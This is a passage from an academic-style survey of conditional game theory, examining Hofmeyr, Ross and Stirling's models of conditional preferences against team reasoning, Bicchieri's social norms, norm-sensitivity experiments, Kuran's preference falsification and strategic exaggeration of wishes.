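Multiplying the tables leaves only two combinations of wishes with a score above zero: both players want High (2/3), or both want Low (1/3). The ex post utilities are therefore the original payoffs divided by three, and both equilibria remain, as Hofmeyr and Ross acknowledge.

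High ranks above Low only at the next step. The group utility, which scores each joint action by how well it fits the players' wishes, is 2/3 if both choose High and 1/3 if both choose Low. Each player's individual utility is also 2/3 for High and 1/3 for Low. High is therefore a consensus choice, meaning it has the highest group utility and the highest individual utility for each player.

The assumption that 2/3 is more than 1/3 is fair, since it is part of what makes the game Hi-Lo. But the conditional preferences are not needed to get the result. The second player's own inclination never matters, because the first player gives mismatches no weight. The result would be the same if the second player were inclined nine to one towards Low. The group utility is just the players' shared payoff on a different scale, so the rule that selects High amounts to "choose what is best for both". An orthodox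 theorist could add that rule to the original table and skip the other steps.

The individual utilities don't provide a better reason for choosing High. Each is the sum of a player's payoffs across the other player's two actions (2 + 0 for High, 0 + 1 for Low), divided by three. A player who expected the other to choose at random would rank the actions the same way. Hofmeyr and Ross mention this explanation for choosing High but find it unconvincing for such a simple game.

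If the two matching outcomes are equally good, the method selects neither. When two people have to name the same side of a coin, they tend to say heads. A modeller can reproduce this by giving heads a slightly higher utility than tails, but then the method selects heads only because the modeller built in that preference.

### Assurance

In an Assurance game, cooperation is best for both players but risky for anyone who cooperates alone.

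| | II cooperates | II defects |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **I defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is better if the other player cooperates, and defecting is better if the other defects, so there are again two equilibria. Hofmeyr and Ross's conditional Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a game of this kind. Its first player gives a weight of 0.6 to mutual cooperation, 0.3 to exploiting the second player and 0.1 to mutual defection. The second player's own inclinations (0.3, 0.6 and 0.1) count only if the first wants to exploit it.

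The table below lists every combination of wishes with a score above zero. The last column shows the joint action that results if each player does its own part of what it wants.

| First player wants | Second player wants | Score | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| both to cooperate | both to cooperate | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | both cooperate |
| to exploit the second | both to cooperate | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | only the second cooperates |
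| to exploit the second | to exploit the first | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | both defect |
| to exploit the second | both to defect | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | both defect |
| both to defect | both to defect | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | both defect |

The scores add up to the group utilities given earlier, 0.60 for mutual cooperation and 0.31 for mutual defection. Cooperation also has the higher individual utility for both players, 0.60 to 0.40 for the first and 0.69 to 0.31 for the second, so it is a consensus choice.

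Here the conditional preferences do affect the result, since without them the second player would exploit a cooperative partner. The change comes from the first line of the table, where the second player gives up exploitation completely because the first wants cooperation. Suppose the second player instead gave cooperation a share t of its weight in that case and exploitation the rest. Its ex post utility would be 0.6t + 0.09 for mutual cooperation and 0.6(1 − t) + 0.18 for exploitation. Cooperation would then be an equilibrium only if t were at least 0.575. The modeller has to choose t, which measures how much the second player defers to the first.

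Mutual cooperation is not always a consensus choice when both players are more willing to cooperate than to exploit, contrary to what Hofmeyr and Ross say. Suppose the first player's numbers are 0.4 for cooperation, 0.35 for exploitation and 0.25 for mutual defection, and the second player's are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The ex post utilities are as follows.

| | II cooperates | II defects |
|---|---|---|
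| **I cooperates** | 0.40, 0.505 | 0, 0.07 |
| **I defects** | 0.35, 0 | 0.25, 0.425 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players are better off when both cooperate. But mutual defection has the higher group utility, 0.495 compared with 0.40. There is no consensus choice, and if the players negotiate by Stirling's procedure and break ties by group utility, they both defect. The first player ranks the four outcomes in the same order as before, so only the sizes of the numbers have changed. Cooperation can be a consensus choice only if the first player puts more than half of its total weight on it.

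The group utility goes wrong because it counts wishes that neither player can fulfil. If each player wants to exploit the other, each wants to defect, and the method counts this as support for mutual defection even though neither wants that outcome. It does the same when the first player wants to exploit the second and only the second wants mutual defection. A simple rule that chooses the equilibrium better for both players would have selected cooperation in both examples.

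### Asking what we should do

Team reasoning is another way to reach the better equilibrium. The economist Robert Sugden proposed it in the 1990s, and Bacharach developed a detailed version. A player who reasons as an individual asks what to do given what the other will probably do. In Hi-Lo this only leads to another question, because the other player is asking the same thing. A player who reasons as part of a team asks which combination of actions is best for the team, then does its part. In Hi-Lo the best combination is for both to choose High, so each chooses High.

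Bacharach compared team reasoning to having a director who works out the best plan and tells everyone what to do. It is "do-it-yourself direction", because each member works out the same plan. People who reason this way care about the team's payoff instead of their own, and they treat the team as the one making the decision. The second change solves Hi-Lo. The players' payoffs were already identical, so the first change alone would leave both equilibria in place.

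Bacharach also considered teams whose members can't be sure that everyone is reasoning as a team. Suppose that each player in Hi-Lo does so with probability ω and otherwise chooses Low. If the plan is High, both players choose High with probability ω² and both choose Low with probability (1 − ω)². The team's expected total payoff is

4ω² + 2(1 − ω)²,

while a plan of Low guarantees 2. High is the better plan only if ω is above 2/3. A team reasoner therefore doesn't always choose High, and the theory gives a reason for caution that the consensus choice leaves out.

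The theory also needs to explain when people think of themselves as a team. Bacharach proposed that they are more likely to do so when they see that they have a common interest, that only joint action can achieve it, and that individual reasoning might fail to achieve it. Hi-Lo clearly meets these conditions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player also has a reason to exploit the other, so Bacharach expected team reasoning to be less common there.

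### Whether conditional games are more general

Hofmeyr and Ross accept that people sometimes reason as Bacharach described, but doubt that groups usually act together this way. They point to experiments in which children as young as 14 months help adults who pretend to be struggling with a task. Adults, too, often copy successful or high-status people without thinking. Hofmeyr and Ross still count such behaviour as a choice, because the right incentive could change it. A conditional game represents how one person's preferences respond to another's, whether or not the response involves reasoning, so they regard team reasoning as a special case.

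This is a good argument against treating deliberation as necessary. It is a weaker argument for conditional preferences in particular, because an ordinary utility function doesn't describe how people reason either. The evidence about infants doesn't favour either representation, because a child with a fixed preference for seeing people finish what they started would behave the same way as a child whose preference depends on what the adult wants.

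Conditional games also apply to groups whose members have opposed interests. According to Stirling and Tummolini, business partners coordinate by dividing up work, and tennis players coordinate by systematically opposing each other. They criticise team reasoning and several other theories for keeping preferences fixed and unconditional. They also distinguish coordination in which everyone arrives with an assigned part from coordination that emerges as people respond to each other. They think the emergent kind suits autonomous agents better.

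The train ticket example is a useful test of this claim because A and B want to travel together, but A prefers south and B prefers north. Converting A's payoffs of 3 and 2 into shares gives 0.6 for both going south and 0.4 for both going north. If B's preferences depend on A's in the way that Hofmeyr and Ross assume for Hi-Lo, both end up with those utilities, and the group utility is higher for south. If A's preferences depend on B's instead, it is higher for north. Team reasoning that adds up the payoffs gives 5 for each destination, so it favours neither. The conditional game favours one only because the modeller has already decided who defers to whom. This is reasonable for a manager and an employee, but less helpful for two friends who have not settled who should defer.

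Lerique agrees that conditional games are formally more general but defends team reasoning on two grounds. First, in practice, people using conditional preferences may need a lot of communication or calculation to find out what the others want, while team reasoners only need to understand the game and think of themselves as a team. Second, Sugden's project is broader than solving games. Sugden wants economists to judge markets by the opportunities they offer for mutual benefit instead of by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which experiments show to be unstable. Because this approach tries to rely less on preferences, a more general theory of preferences doesn't replace it.

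Team reasoning also has an advantage in Hi-Lo itself, because it explains why a player should choose High, which is the player's part in the best plan. In the conditional game, the players need a reason to act on the group utility, and a team reasoner would say "because it is best for us." Hofmeyr and Ross's model can describe people who act on that reason, or who have learned to act as if they did, but it does not supply a different reason.

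### Finding a partner by touch

Lerique (2022) looks for a common test of these theories in perceptual crossing experiments. Two people each move a marker along an invisible line and feel a vibration when it touches something. The line also contains fixed objects and, for each person, a "shadow" that copies the movements of the other's marker at a set distance. Each person's task is to click when they touch their partner's marker. Both people feel a vibration when their markers touch, but when one touches the other's shadow, only the person touching it feels the vibration.

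In the original version, people were about as likely to click after touching the shadow as after touching the marker. More of the clicks were on the marker because both people turned back towards each other when their markers touched, which made these encounters more frequent. In a later version, the experimenters told the pairs to help each other, gave each person a single click in each one-minute round, and scored the pairs in a tournament. Pairs then began to take turns, with one person moving back and forth while the other kept still.

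Lerique models each encounter with an object as a choice between engaging less, which means moving on or waiting passively, and engaging more, which means interacting actively and takes longer. In one example, one in three objects is the partner, and a player can engage less with three objects in the time it takes to engage more with one. When the object is the partner, the player's chance of recognising them is 4% if the partner engages less, 10% if only the partner engages more, and 35% if both engage more. In the time it takes to engage more with one object, a player's chance of finding the partner is as follows.

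| | Partner engages less | Partner engages more |
|---|---|---|
| **Player engages less** | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| **Player engages more** | 1.3% | 11.7% |

The four chances are in the same order as the payoffs in the Assurance game above, so engaging more is worthwhile only if the partner does the same. But this result depends on how much active interaction helps. If the chance of recognition when both engage more were 28% instead of 35%, the 11.7% figure would fall to 9.3%. Each person would then do better by engaging less, whatever the partner did, although both would still do better if both engaged more than if both engaged less. The game would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lerique excludes this case by assuming that active interaction improves recognition enough to justify the extra time, citing earlier findings that people are more clearly aware of their partner when they take turns and interact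 for longer. The model also leaves out mistaken clicks and reduces continuous movement to two options.

Lerique's article reinterprets earlier experiments and reports no new ones. It gives some reason to think that participants face an Assurance game, and the experiments show that pairs learn to coordinate in it. The article does not test conditional game theory. Lerique leaves a conditional analysis of the task for later work and only suggests that such an analysis could probably explain the coordination. Nobody measured whether a participant's preferences changed in response to the partner's. Because the experimenters told participants to cooperate and scored them in pairs, both players already wanted the same thing and had good reason to think of themselves as a team. A better test would give one participant a personal reason to prefer a certain outcome, then compare partners who know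 about it with partners who don't.

Lerique also points out that neither theory explains how turn-taking developed. Both start from a fixed list of actions, but the participants invented ways of interacting as they went along.

### The ultimatum minigame

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything. Stirling and his co-authors use a version with only two possible offers. If the sum is $10 and the proposer can offer either $5 or $2, the payoffs in dollars are as follows, with the proposer's first.

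| | Responder accepts | Responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **High offer** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Low offer** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both players in the ultimatum game care only about money, the responder should accept any offer, so the proposer should make the low offer. In experiments, proposers often make fair offers and responders often reject unfair ones. This behavior looks stranger in the table than it is, because the table has no entry for a responder who accepts the high offer and rejects the low one.

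Stirling and Felin represent such a responder with conditional utilities. They describe the proposer by an intemperance index τ, which measures greed, and the responder by an indignation index δ, which measures how easily the responder takes offence. Both run from 0 to 1. (Their article describes a τ close to 1 as extreme greed, but its formula gives the high offer a utility of τ, which would make the greediest proposer the most generous. The formulas below use 1 − τ instead, as the 2008 paper by Archibald and colleagues does.)

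- The proposer's utility is 1 − τ for the high offer and τ for the low one.
- If the proposer wants the high offer, the responder's utility is 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting.
- If the proposer wants the low offer, the responder's utility is 1 − δ for accepting and δ for rejecting.

Each player ranks only its own actions, so multiplying these utilities gives the group utility directly:

| | Responder accepts | Responder rejects |
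|---|---|---|
| **High offer** | 1 − τ | 0 |
| **Low offer** | τ(1 − δ) | τδ |

The proposer's individual utilities favour the high offer if τ is below 1/2. Adding up the columns gives the responder 1 − τδ for accepting and τδ for rejecting, so the responder prefers to accept if τδ is below 1/2. The outcome with the highest group utility matches both players' individual preferences in three regions.

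For a high offer to be made and accepted, the proposer must have τ < 1/2. The group utility of 1 − τ is then above 1/2 and therefore higher than any other, and the responder is certain to prefer accepting. Indignation does not affect this case.

For the group to favor a low offer that is accepted, it must prefer this outcome to a high offer, which requires τ(1 − δ) > 1 − τ, or τ > 1/(2 − δ). It must also prefer acceptance to rejection, which requires δ < 1/2. Both players' own preferences then agree with the group's.

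The group prefers a low offer followed by rejection if δ > 1/2 and τδ > 1 − τ. The second condition is equivalent to τ > 1/(1 + δ). But the responder prefers to reject only if τ > 1/(2δ). This threshold is higher for any δ below 1, so it is the one τ must exceed.

Everywhere else, the group utility conflicts with at least one player's preference. With τ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, for example, the group utility is 0.48 for a rejected low offer, 0.40 for an accepted high offer and 0.12 for an accepted low offer. The group utility is highest for the rejected low offer, in which nobody gets any money, but the responder prefers accepting to rejecting by 0.52 to 0.48.

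That preference for accepting makes little sense in this game, because the responder sees the offer before answering. The proposer prefers the low offer, and in that case the responder's utilities are 0.8 for rejecting and 0.2 for accepting. The responder's ex post utilities favour accepting only because they also include the case where the proposer wants the high offer, which is irrelevant once the low offer has arrived. If the responder instead uses the row that matches the offer, it accepts every high offer and rejects low ones whenever δ is above 1/2. This is a more sensible description of indignation, but it adds little to the definition of δ.

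The utilities also don't depend on the amounts of money. A responder with δ = 0.8 rejects a low offer of $4.90 as readily as one of $0.10. To predict how rejections vary with the size of the offer, a modeller would have to make δ depend on that size.

### The satisficing version

Archibald and colleagues had analysed the same minigame in 2008 with satisficing theory, which compares each action's selectability (its benefits) with its rejectability (its costs). The selectabilities are the same as the utilities above. The costs relate to the risk that nobody gets anything. The proposer's rejectability is τ(1 − δ) for the high offer and 1 − τ(1 − δ) for the low one, so a low offer is more costly if the responder is easily offended. With the threshold q at 1, the proposer accepts the high offer if

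1 − τ ≥ τ(1 − δ),

which means that τ can be as high as 1/(2 − δ). A proposer with τ = 0.6 makes the high offer to a responder with δ = 0.8, but the low offer to one with δ = 0.2. In Stirling and Felin's version, the same proposer prefers the low offer in both cases. The satisficing version is therefore better at representing a proposer who expects unfair offers to fail.

Archibald and colleagues model the proposer's caution by putting the responder's δ directly into a fixed formula for the proposer's costs, rather than using a table of conditional preferences with a row for each thing the responder might want. They say the proposer may hold back out of kindness, a dislike of inequality or fear of rejection, and that the motive is not important for their purposes. The motive is important for a theory of deference, however, because a proposer who only fears rejection is not deferring to what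 the responder wants.

The responder's test is again whether τδ is below 1/2. The next table compares the two versions for five pairs of players. The third column shows the outcome that the group and both players agree on. The fourth shows the compromise at q = 1, which must be acceptable to the group and both players.

| τ | δ | Stirling and Felin | Archibald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | high, accepted | high, accepted |
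| 0.8 | 0.3 | low, accepted | low, accepted |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | no agreement | high, accepted |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | low, rejected | no compromise |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | low, rejected | low, rejected |

In the fourth row, the satisficing proposer makes the high offer and the responder rejects it. The responder does so because the calculation gives a weight of 0.7 to the proposer's liking for the low offer, even though the proposer has decided against that offer. Archibald and colleagues attribute such rejections to unreasonable indignation, but on the hypothesis that the proposer wants the high offer, all of this responder's benefits come from accepting and all of its costs from rejecting. The group never finds this outcome acceptable, so the result is a failure to compromise rather than a rejected fair offer.

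### Evidence about rejected offers

Neither version has been fitted to data. Archibald and colleagues describe their results as consistent with experiments, but do not claim to represent actual human behaviour. The consistency is weak evidence because each model has two free parameters and can produce accepted high offers, accepted low offers and rejected low offers, which covers nearly everything people do in this game. To test either model, an experimenter would have to estimate τ and δ from some of a person's choices and use them to predict the rest.

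Fixed preferences can also explain rejections. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) combine concern for other people's payoffs with moral concerns in a single model. They show that, for the preferences they consider, a responder rejects some positive offers if and only if the responder is at least somewhat spiteful. In the minigame, suppose the responder's utility is its own money minus s times the proposer's. The low offer is then worth 2 − 8s, the high offer is worth 5 − 5s, and rejecting is worth 0, so a responder with s between 1/4 and 1 rejects the low offer and accepts the high one. Unlike the indignation index, this formula predicts that better offers are easier to accept.

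An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the proposer state a preferred offer and then drawing the actual offer at random. A responder with the fixed spite in this formula would treat every $2 offer alike, while one whose preferences depend on what the proposer wants would be more willing to accept $2 from a proposer who had wanted to offer $5.

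## Conditional preferences and social norms

People also defer to groups. Someone who waits for passengers to get off a train before boarding defers to what people on a platform generally expect, without knowing what any particular passenger wants. Social scientists call an informal rule that rests on such expectations a social norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains norms using conditional preferences, a term Stirling also uses, but her conditions differ from his.

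### Bicchieri's definition

Bicchieri gives her definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- *Empirical expectations*: they believe that enough other people follow the rule.
- *Normative expectations*: they believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it. Some people also need to believe that the others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

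How many people are "enough" varies from person to person. A social norm requires a situation where interests conflict but everyone can gain from cooperating, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Driving on the right is a convention and not a social norm, since nobody is tempted to drive on the left when everyone else keeps right.

A norm can exist without anyone following it, because the definition requires only that people would prefer to conform if the conditions held. People may also avoid the situations where it applies. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return.

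*The Rules We Live By* distinguishes norm-following from kindness by comparing how four types of player rank the outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Player | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Narrowly self-interested | exploit the other; both cooperate; both defect; be exploited |
| Benevolent | both cooperate; both defect; be exploited; exploit the other |
| Purely altruistic | be exploited; both cooperate; both defect; exploit the other |
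| Follower of a cooperative norm | both cooperate; both defect; exploit the other; be exploited |

The benevolent player would rather be exploited than exploit someone, while the norm follower may prefer the reverse. If both players follow the norm, they play an Assurance game, so the norm turns a conflict into a coordination problem.

### Expectations and wishes

Neither of Bicchieri's conditions refers to what other people want for themselves. Suppose everyone in an office stays until seven and thinks colleagues ought to, although they would all rather go home at five. A new employee who defers to their wishes would suggest leaving at five, while one who follows the norm would stay. Conversely, if a colleague wants help moving house but nobody thinks colleagues owe each other such help, only the employee who defers to wishes has a reason to offer it.

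According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), beliefs about what others think one ought to do often affect behaviour when a person's own view of what is right does not. The distinction matters in practice because people can be wrong about what others think.

Conditional game theory could represent both of Bicchieri's conditions, because a conjecture can be about what someone thinks should happen, like a normative expectation, or about what will happen, like an empirical one. A modeller would need both kinds of conjecture for each person, since Bicchieri's norm follower conforms only if both conditions hold. A table with a row for each combination of conjectures could express this requirement, and could also include a threshold such as "conform if at least three of the other four do".

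Ross and colleagues accept that norms are conditional but doubt Bicchieri's sharp distinction between social norms and unconditional moral ones. They suspect very few people would keep following a burdensome norm if they expected nobody else to follow it.

### A fixed sensitivity to norms

The model that Ross and colleagues build on keeps preferences fixed. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, propose that people lose utility when they depart from a norm and that some people mind this more than others. In its simplest form, the utility of an action is

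utility = material payoff − φ · (cost of departing from the norm),

where φ is the person's sensitivity to norms. Other people's payoffs do not appear in the formula. Someone with a high φ will share a windfall equally if the norm is to share, but will keep money they have earned if the norm allows it.

To measure φ, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had participants move a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen. Each light turned green after five seconds, but the figure could walk on before then. Participants started with €8 and lost €0.08 per second, so waiting at every light cost about €2. The instructions said the rule was to wait for green, but gave no reason to obey it. Even so, 62.5% of participants waited at least 25 seconds in total. When the instructions didn't mention a rule, only 12.5% did.

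Participants then played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Without telling them, the experimenters grouped the rule-followers, who had waited longer, separately from the rule-breakers, who had waited less. Both kinds of group began by contributing about 58% of their money. By the tenth round, the rule-followers were contributing 64% and the rule-breakers 29%.

In groups that the experimenters had not sorted, waiting time at the traffic lights did not predict contributions, which suggests that the lights did not simply identify generous people. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that the norm is conditional cooperation, which means contributing as long as the others do. A rule-follower in a mixed group therefore stops contributing when the rule-breakers stop. More direct evidence for this is weaker. In the mixed groups, people who had waited longer responded more to what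 others had contributed, but the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.078).

The traffic-light task also measures something simpler than Bicchieri's conditional preference. Participants did not know whether others were waiting, so those who waited were obeying an instruction without evidence that anyone else obeyed it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov acknowledge that participants may have waited to please the experimenter, but argue that wanting to do so is itself a sensitivity to norms.

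### Spreading influence before the game

In this model, φ never changes. Ross and colleagues wanted to represent how a group can make its members more sensitive to a norm. They use their Markov chain method to find the members' settled preferences, and the members then play an ordinary public goods game with those preferences.

Their simulated groups have four members, who can each contribute $50, $25 or nothing to a shared fund per round. Every dollar in the fund pays 50 cents to each member. If nobody contributes, everyone ends the round with $50; if everyone contributes $25, everyone ends with $75. The norm is to contribute $25. Contributing $50 violates it as much as contributing nothing, although everyone would end with $100 if all four contributed $50.

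In the fixed-preference version, the norm applies only if the average contribution in the previous round was exactly $25. A member who contributes $25 instead of nothing gets half of it back, so conforming costs $12.50. Contributing nothing gives a member a disutility of 18.877φ. A member therefore conforms if φ is above 12.5/18.877, or about 0.662. Ross and colleagues drew each member's φ at random from a range centred on this threshold and chose the opening contributions at random.

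In the version with influence, each member has a table with a row for every combination of contributions that the other three might want to make. If those contributions add up to $75, an average of $25 each, the norm applies and multipliers change the member's φ. A multiplier above 1 makes contributing $25 more attractive, and multipliers below 1 make contributing $50 or nothing less attractive. Here are two of the rows for a member with φ at the threshold and multipliers of 0.5 for $50, 3 for $25 and 0.5 for nothing:

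| If the other three want to contribute | Utility of $50 | Utility of $25 | Utility of $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 in total | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| nothing | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Bicchieri's norm follower responds to what others do and what they think is right, whereas this member responds to what the others want to contribute. Ross and colleagues say the norm emerges when the group's preferences for cooperation converge.

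### The results of the simulation

The simulation compares a population whose preferences are fixed with one whose members influence each other at the start of the game and at random points during it. Each figure in the last two columns is the number of times a population complied with the norm in 100 trials of 50 rounds.

| Multiplier for $50 | Multiplier for $25 | Multiplier for $0 | Fixed preferences | With influence |
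|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 194 | 392 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 152 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 164 | 2,303 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 185 | 2,598 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 105 | 147 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 124 | 1,568 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 126 | 4,653 |

Influence increased compliance about 37-fold with the most favourable multipliers and made no clear difference with the least favourable. The multipliers do not affect the fixed population, so its counts vary from 105 to 194 by chance alone, and 147 falls within that range.

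Making it less attractive to contribute nothing had a large effect, while making it less attractive to contribute $50 had almost none. Influence stopped working as the multiplier for $25 fell towards 2.2. The preference for $25 has to be strong because it applies in so few rows of the tables. Of the 27 combinations of contributions that the other three might want, only seven add up to $75. The other 20, including those that add up to $100, count as failures to comply, and in those rows a member prefers to contribute nothing. The preference for $25 in the seven rows has to outweigh the preference for nothing in the other 20.

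The fixed population does badly largely because of how the modellers set up the game. Cooperation lasts only if the opening contributions average exactly $25, which happens in 19 of the 81 possible combinations, and all four members have a φ above the threshold, which has a probability of 1/16. Both conditions hold in about 1.5% of trials. Otherwise, contributions fall to zero and never recover. By contrast, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's real rule-breakers were still contributing 29% after ten rounds.

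Members of the population with influence do not start from random contributions, they can become more sensitive to the norm, and later episodes of influence can revive cooperation. Much of this could also happen with fixed preferences. If every φ were above the threshold, cooperation would last in about 23 trials out of 100, and if the opening average were also $25, it would last in all of them. The simulation therefore does not show that cooperation requires conditional preferences, though they could explain how a group reaches these favourable conditions.

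Ross and colleagues call the simulation "a formal proof-of-concept" and do not present it as a general result or an empirical theory of norms. They wanted only to show that influence can make a dramatic difference for some values of the multipliers. They did not look for a formula relating the multipliers to compliance, because the values were arbitrary.

### Shaping preferences and reading them

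The simulation illustrates a broader view of how people coordinate. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argued in 2013 that people more often rely on *mindshaping*, in which they influence each other until their preferences and beliefs are easier to predict, than on mindreading, the psychologists' term for working out others' preferences and beliefs from what they do. For example, a new employee who picks up a company's habits becomes predictable to colleagues who never tried to guess what the employee originally wanted. Game theorists usually assume that players mindread, which Zawidzki argued is harder than most theorists suppose.

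In *Economics, social neuroscience, and mindshaping*, Ross and Stirling (2020) describe mindreading as at best a special case that depends on mindshaping, and they offer conditional game theory as a mathematical model of the general process. In *Mindshaping, conditional games, and the Harsanyi Doctrine* (2025), they again argue that people who coordinate often determine their preferences jointly.

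This suggests a division of labour in which a sociologist could use a conditional game to model how a group forms its norms, and an economist could then take the resulting preferences as fixed and study how people respond to incentives. Ross and colleagues want each model to constrain the other. If the conditional game predicts a norm, an ordinary game between people with the resulting preferences should have an equilibrium in which they follow it. If there is no such equilibrium, at least one of the models is wrong.

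Mindshaping need not bring everyone together. Ross and colleagues point out that two pairs of people may each become more united while the pairs grow further apart. Mindshaping can also be coercive, as when a powerful group imposes its values on a weaker one.

*Mindshaping and strategic learning* (2025) proposes conditional game theory as a basis for laboratory experiments that identify mindshaping and measure its effects. Such experiments would have to separate changes in preferences from changes in beliefs. If someone contributes more after talking to a cooperative group, they may have come to value cooperation, or they may simply expect the others to contribute. To tell these apart, an experimenter could have them play with strangers they know nothing about. If they still contribute more than people who never met the group, changed expectations about that group cannot fully explain the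 difference.

### Norms that few people want

Mindreading is most useful when people hide what they want. The economist Timur Kuran studied such cases in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. People may publicly support a norm they dislike because they fear what others would think, and their support then puts the same pressure on everyone else. Kuran used this to explain why the Shah's government in Iran suddenly lost support in 1979, as did the communist governments of Eastern Europe in the late 1980s.

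*Modelling conditionally respected social norms* (Ross and Wang, 2025) describes the three kinds of utility in Kuran's model. *Intrinsic utility* comes from the outcome itself, *reputational utility* from how others respond to the preference a person expresses, and *expressive utility* from being sincere. Kuran sets intrinsic utility aside because one person's public statement hardly affects what society does. A norm can therefore survive if most people value their reputation more than sincerity. People who value sincerity unusually highly speak out first. Each of them makes it easier for others to do the same, until the norm suddenly collapses.

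A fixed-preference game can produce this pattern. Suppose everyone in a large office dislikes wearing a tie. Wearing one lowers a person's utility by 4 units, and going without lowers it by 5 units multiplied by the share of colleagues who wear one. If everyone wears a tie, a person who goes without loses 5 units instead of 4, so nobody stops. If nobody wears one, a person who goes without loses nothing, so nobody starts. Both situations are equilibria, although everyone would be better off without ties. Once the share of colleagues who wear ties falls below four fifths, everyone still wearing one has a reason to stop.

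According to Ross and colleagues, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model cannot represent such cases because it covers only norms that increase welfare as more people follow them. The 2024 simulation does not produce them either, since its norm makes everyone better off than if nobody contributed. Ross and colleagues report simulating preference falsification in their 2023 chapter, in a setting where outcomes differ only in how risky they are. That chapter models norms in a multi-player trust game and uses Kuran's idea that a disliked norm can survive by suppressing public displays of discontent.

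The method used in 2024 is poorly suited to Kuran's cases, because its rounds of influence normally end in the same settled state wherever they start. Kuran's explanation requires two possible states, since the norm can be secure one month and gone the next while people's private preferences stay the same. Under the formula from the trip example, settled preferences are averages of people's own inclinations, so a norm that nobody wants cannot survive unless everyone defers completely.

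A norm that only a few people want can survive if those people are influential. Suppose a boss who defers to nobody gives ties a utility of 0.9, while the staff have an inclination of 0.3 for ties and defer to the boss with a weight of 0.8. The staff's final utility for ties is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78, so they now want to wear ties and are not hiding a dislike of them. To represent hidden dislike, a modeller would need to separate each person's private preference from the one they express, and have other people respond only to the expressed one.

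Conditional game theory is better suited to a different outcome that Kuran also described, in which people come to want what they have been pretending to want. Ross and colleagues accept that games with fixed preferences can represent people who hide their views, but point out that such games cannot represent this change. The change complicates judgements about welfare, because people may become more satisfied without any change in how they live. That may be welcome if private racists come to share the tolerant views they profess in public, but it is more troubling if a government makes people more satisfied by promoting militant nationalism.

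Mistaken beliefs can also sustain an unpopular norm. Students may drink heavily because they overestimate how much other students drink. Ross and Wang call this pluralistic ignorance and distinguish it from preference falsification, where fear of disapproval is the main obstacle to change. Accurate statistics can gradually correct the students' mistake, whereas people who fear disapproval need to know that others will tolerate their views. In an example from Bicchieri, women wear a veil only because each thinks the others approve of it. This case combines the two problems, since each woman is wrong about what the others think and also feels pressure to conform.

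### How a taste for cooperation can develop

Repeated experience can also create a preference for conditional cooperation, without anyone responding directly to what others want. Mohlin and Rigos (2024), in *Preferences as Heuristics*, start from the fact that people sometimes misjudge which action will benefit them. A taste for an action makes a person more likely to take it when it is worthwhile, but also when it is not. Their model assumes that people develop the taste that gives them the highest average payoff in their environment.

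For example, suppose that cooperating yields 2 units more than defecting in 80% of encounters and 2 units less in the rest. Under a standard formula for random mistakes, someone without a taste for cooperation cooperates 88% of the time when cooperating is better and 12% of the time when it is worse. The best taste equals a bonus of about 0.94 for cooperating, which raises these figures to 95% and 26% and increases the average gain over always defecting from 1.36 to 1.42. If cooperating were better in only half of encounters, the best taste would be zero.

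The model predicts that people will have stronger preferences for conditional cooperation where they often meet the same partners again or where reputations are reliable. They may then bring these preferences into an anonymous experiment where cooperating does not benefit them. This could explain why Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's participants differed in their sensitivity to norms when they arrived.

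Mohlin and Rigos attribute preferences to what has been profitable, while Ross and colleagues attribute them to other people's preferences. An experiment could compare the two explanations by placing people in groups that express equally strong support for cooperation, but making cooperation profitable in only some of them. If only those groups developed a lasting preference for cooperation, that would favour Mohlin and Rigos's explanation.

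## Kinds of deference and cooperation the definitions miss

### Exaggerated wishes

People can gain by exaggerating their wishes to someone whose preferences are conditional on theirs. In the example of the trip north or south, a B with a deference weight of 0.5 still prefers north if A's utility for north is 0.4, but switches to south if it is 0.1. If A's true utility is 0.4, A can therefore make B switch by claiming 0.1, which lowers B's utility for north from 0.55 to 0.40.

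If B believes whatever A reports, A never has a reason to report a mild preference. An A that leans south does best by claiming 0, and an A that leans north can safely claim 1, so the two always go where A leans. B's weight of 0.5 was supposed to make B defer only to a strong preference, but when A exaggerates, it has the same effect as a weight of 1.

A can also gain by lying about its favourite. In the earlier example with three destinations, B was willing to compromise. It chose north if A wanted west (0.50 against 0.45) and west if A wanted south (0.70 against 0.25). So if A wants only to go west, it gets north by being honest but can get west by claiming to want south.

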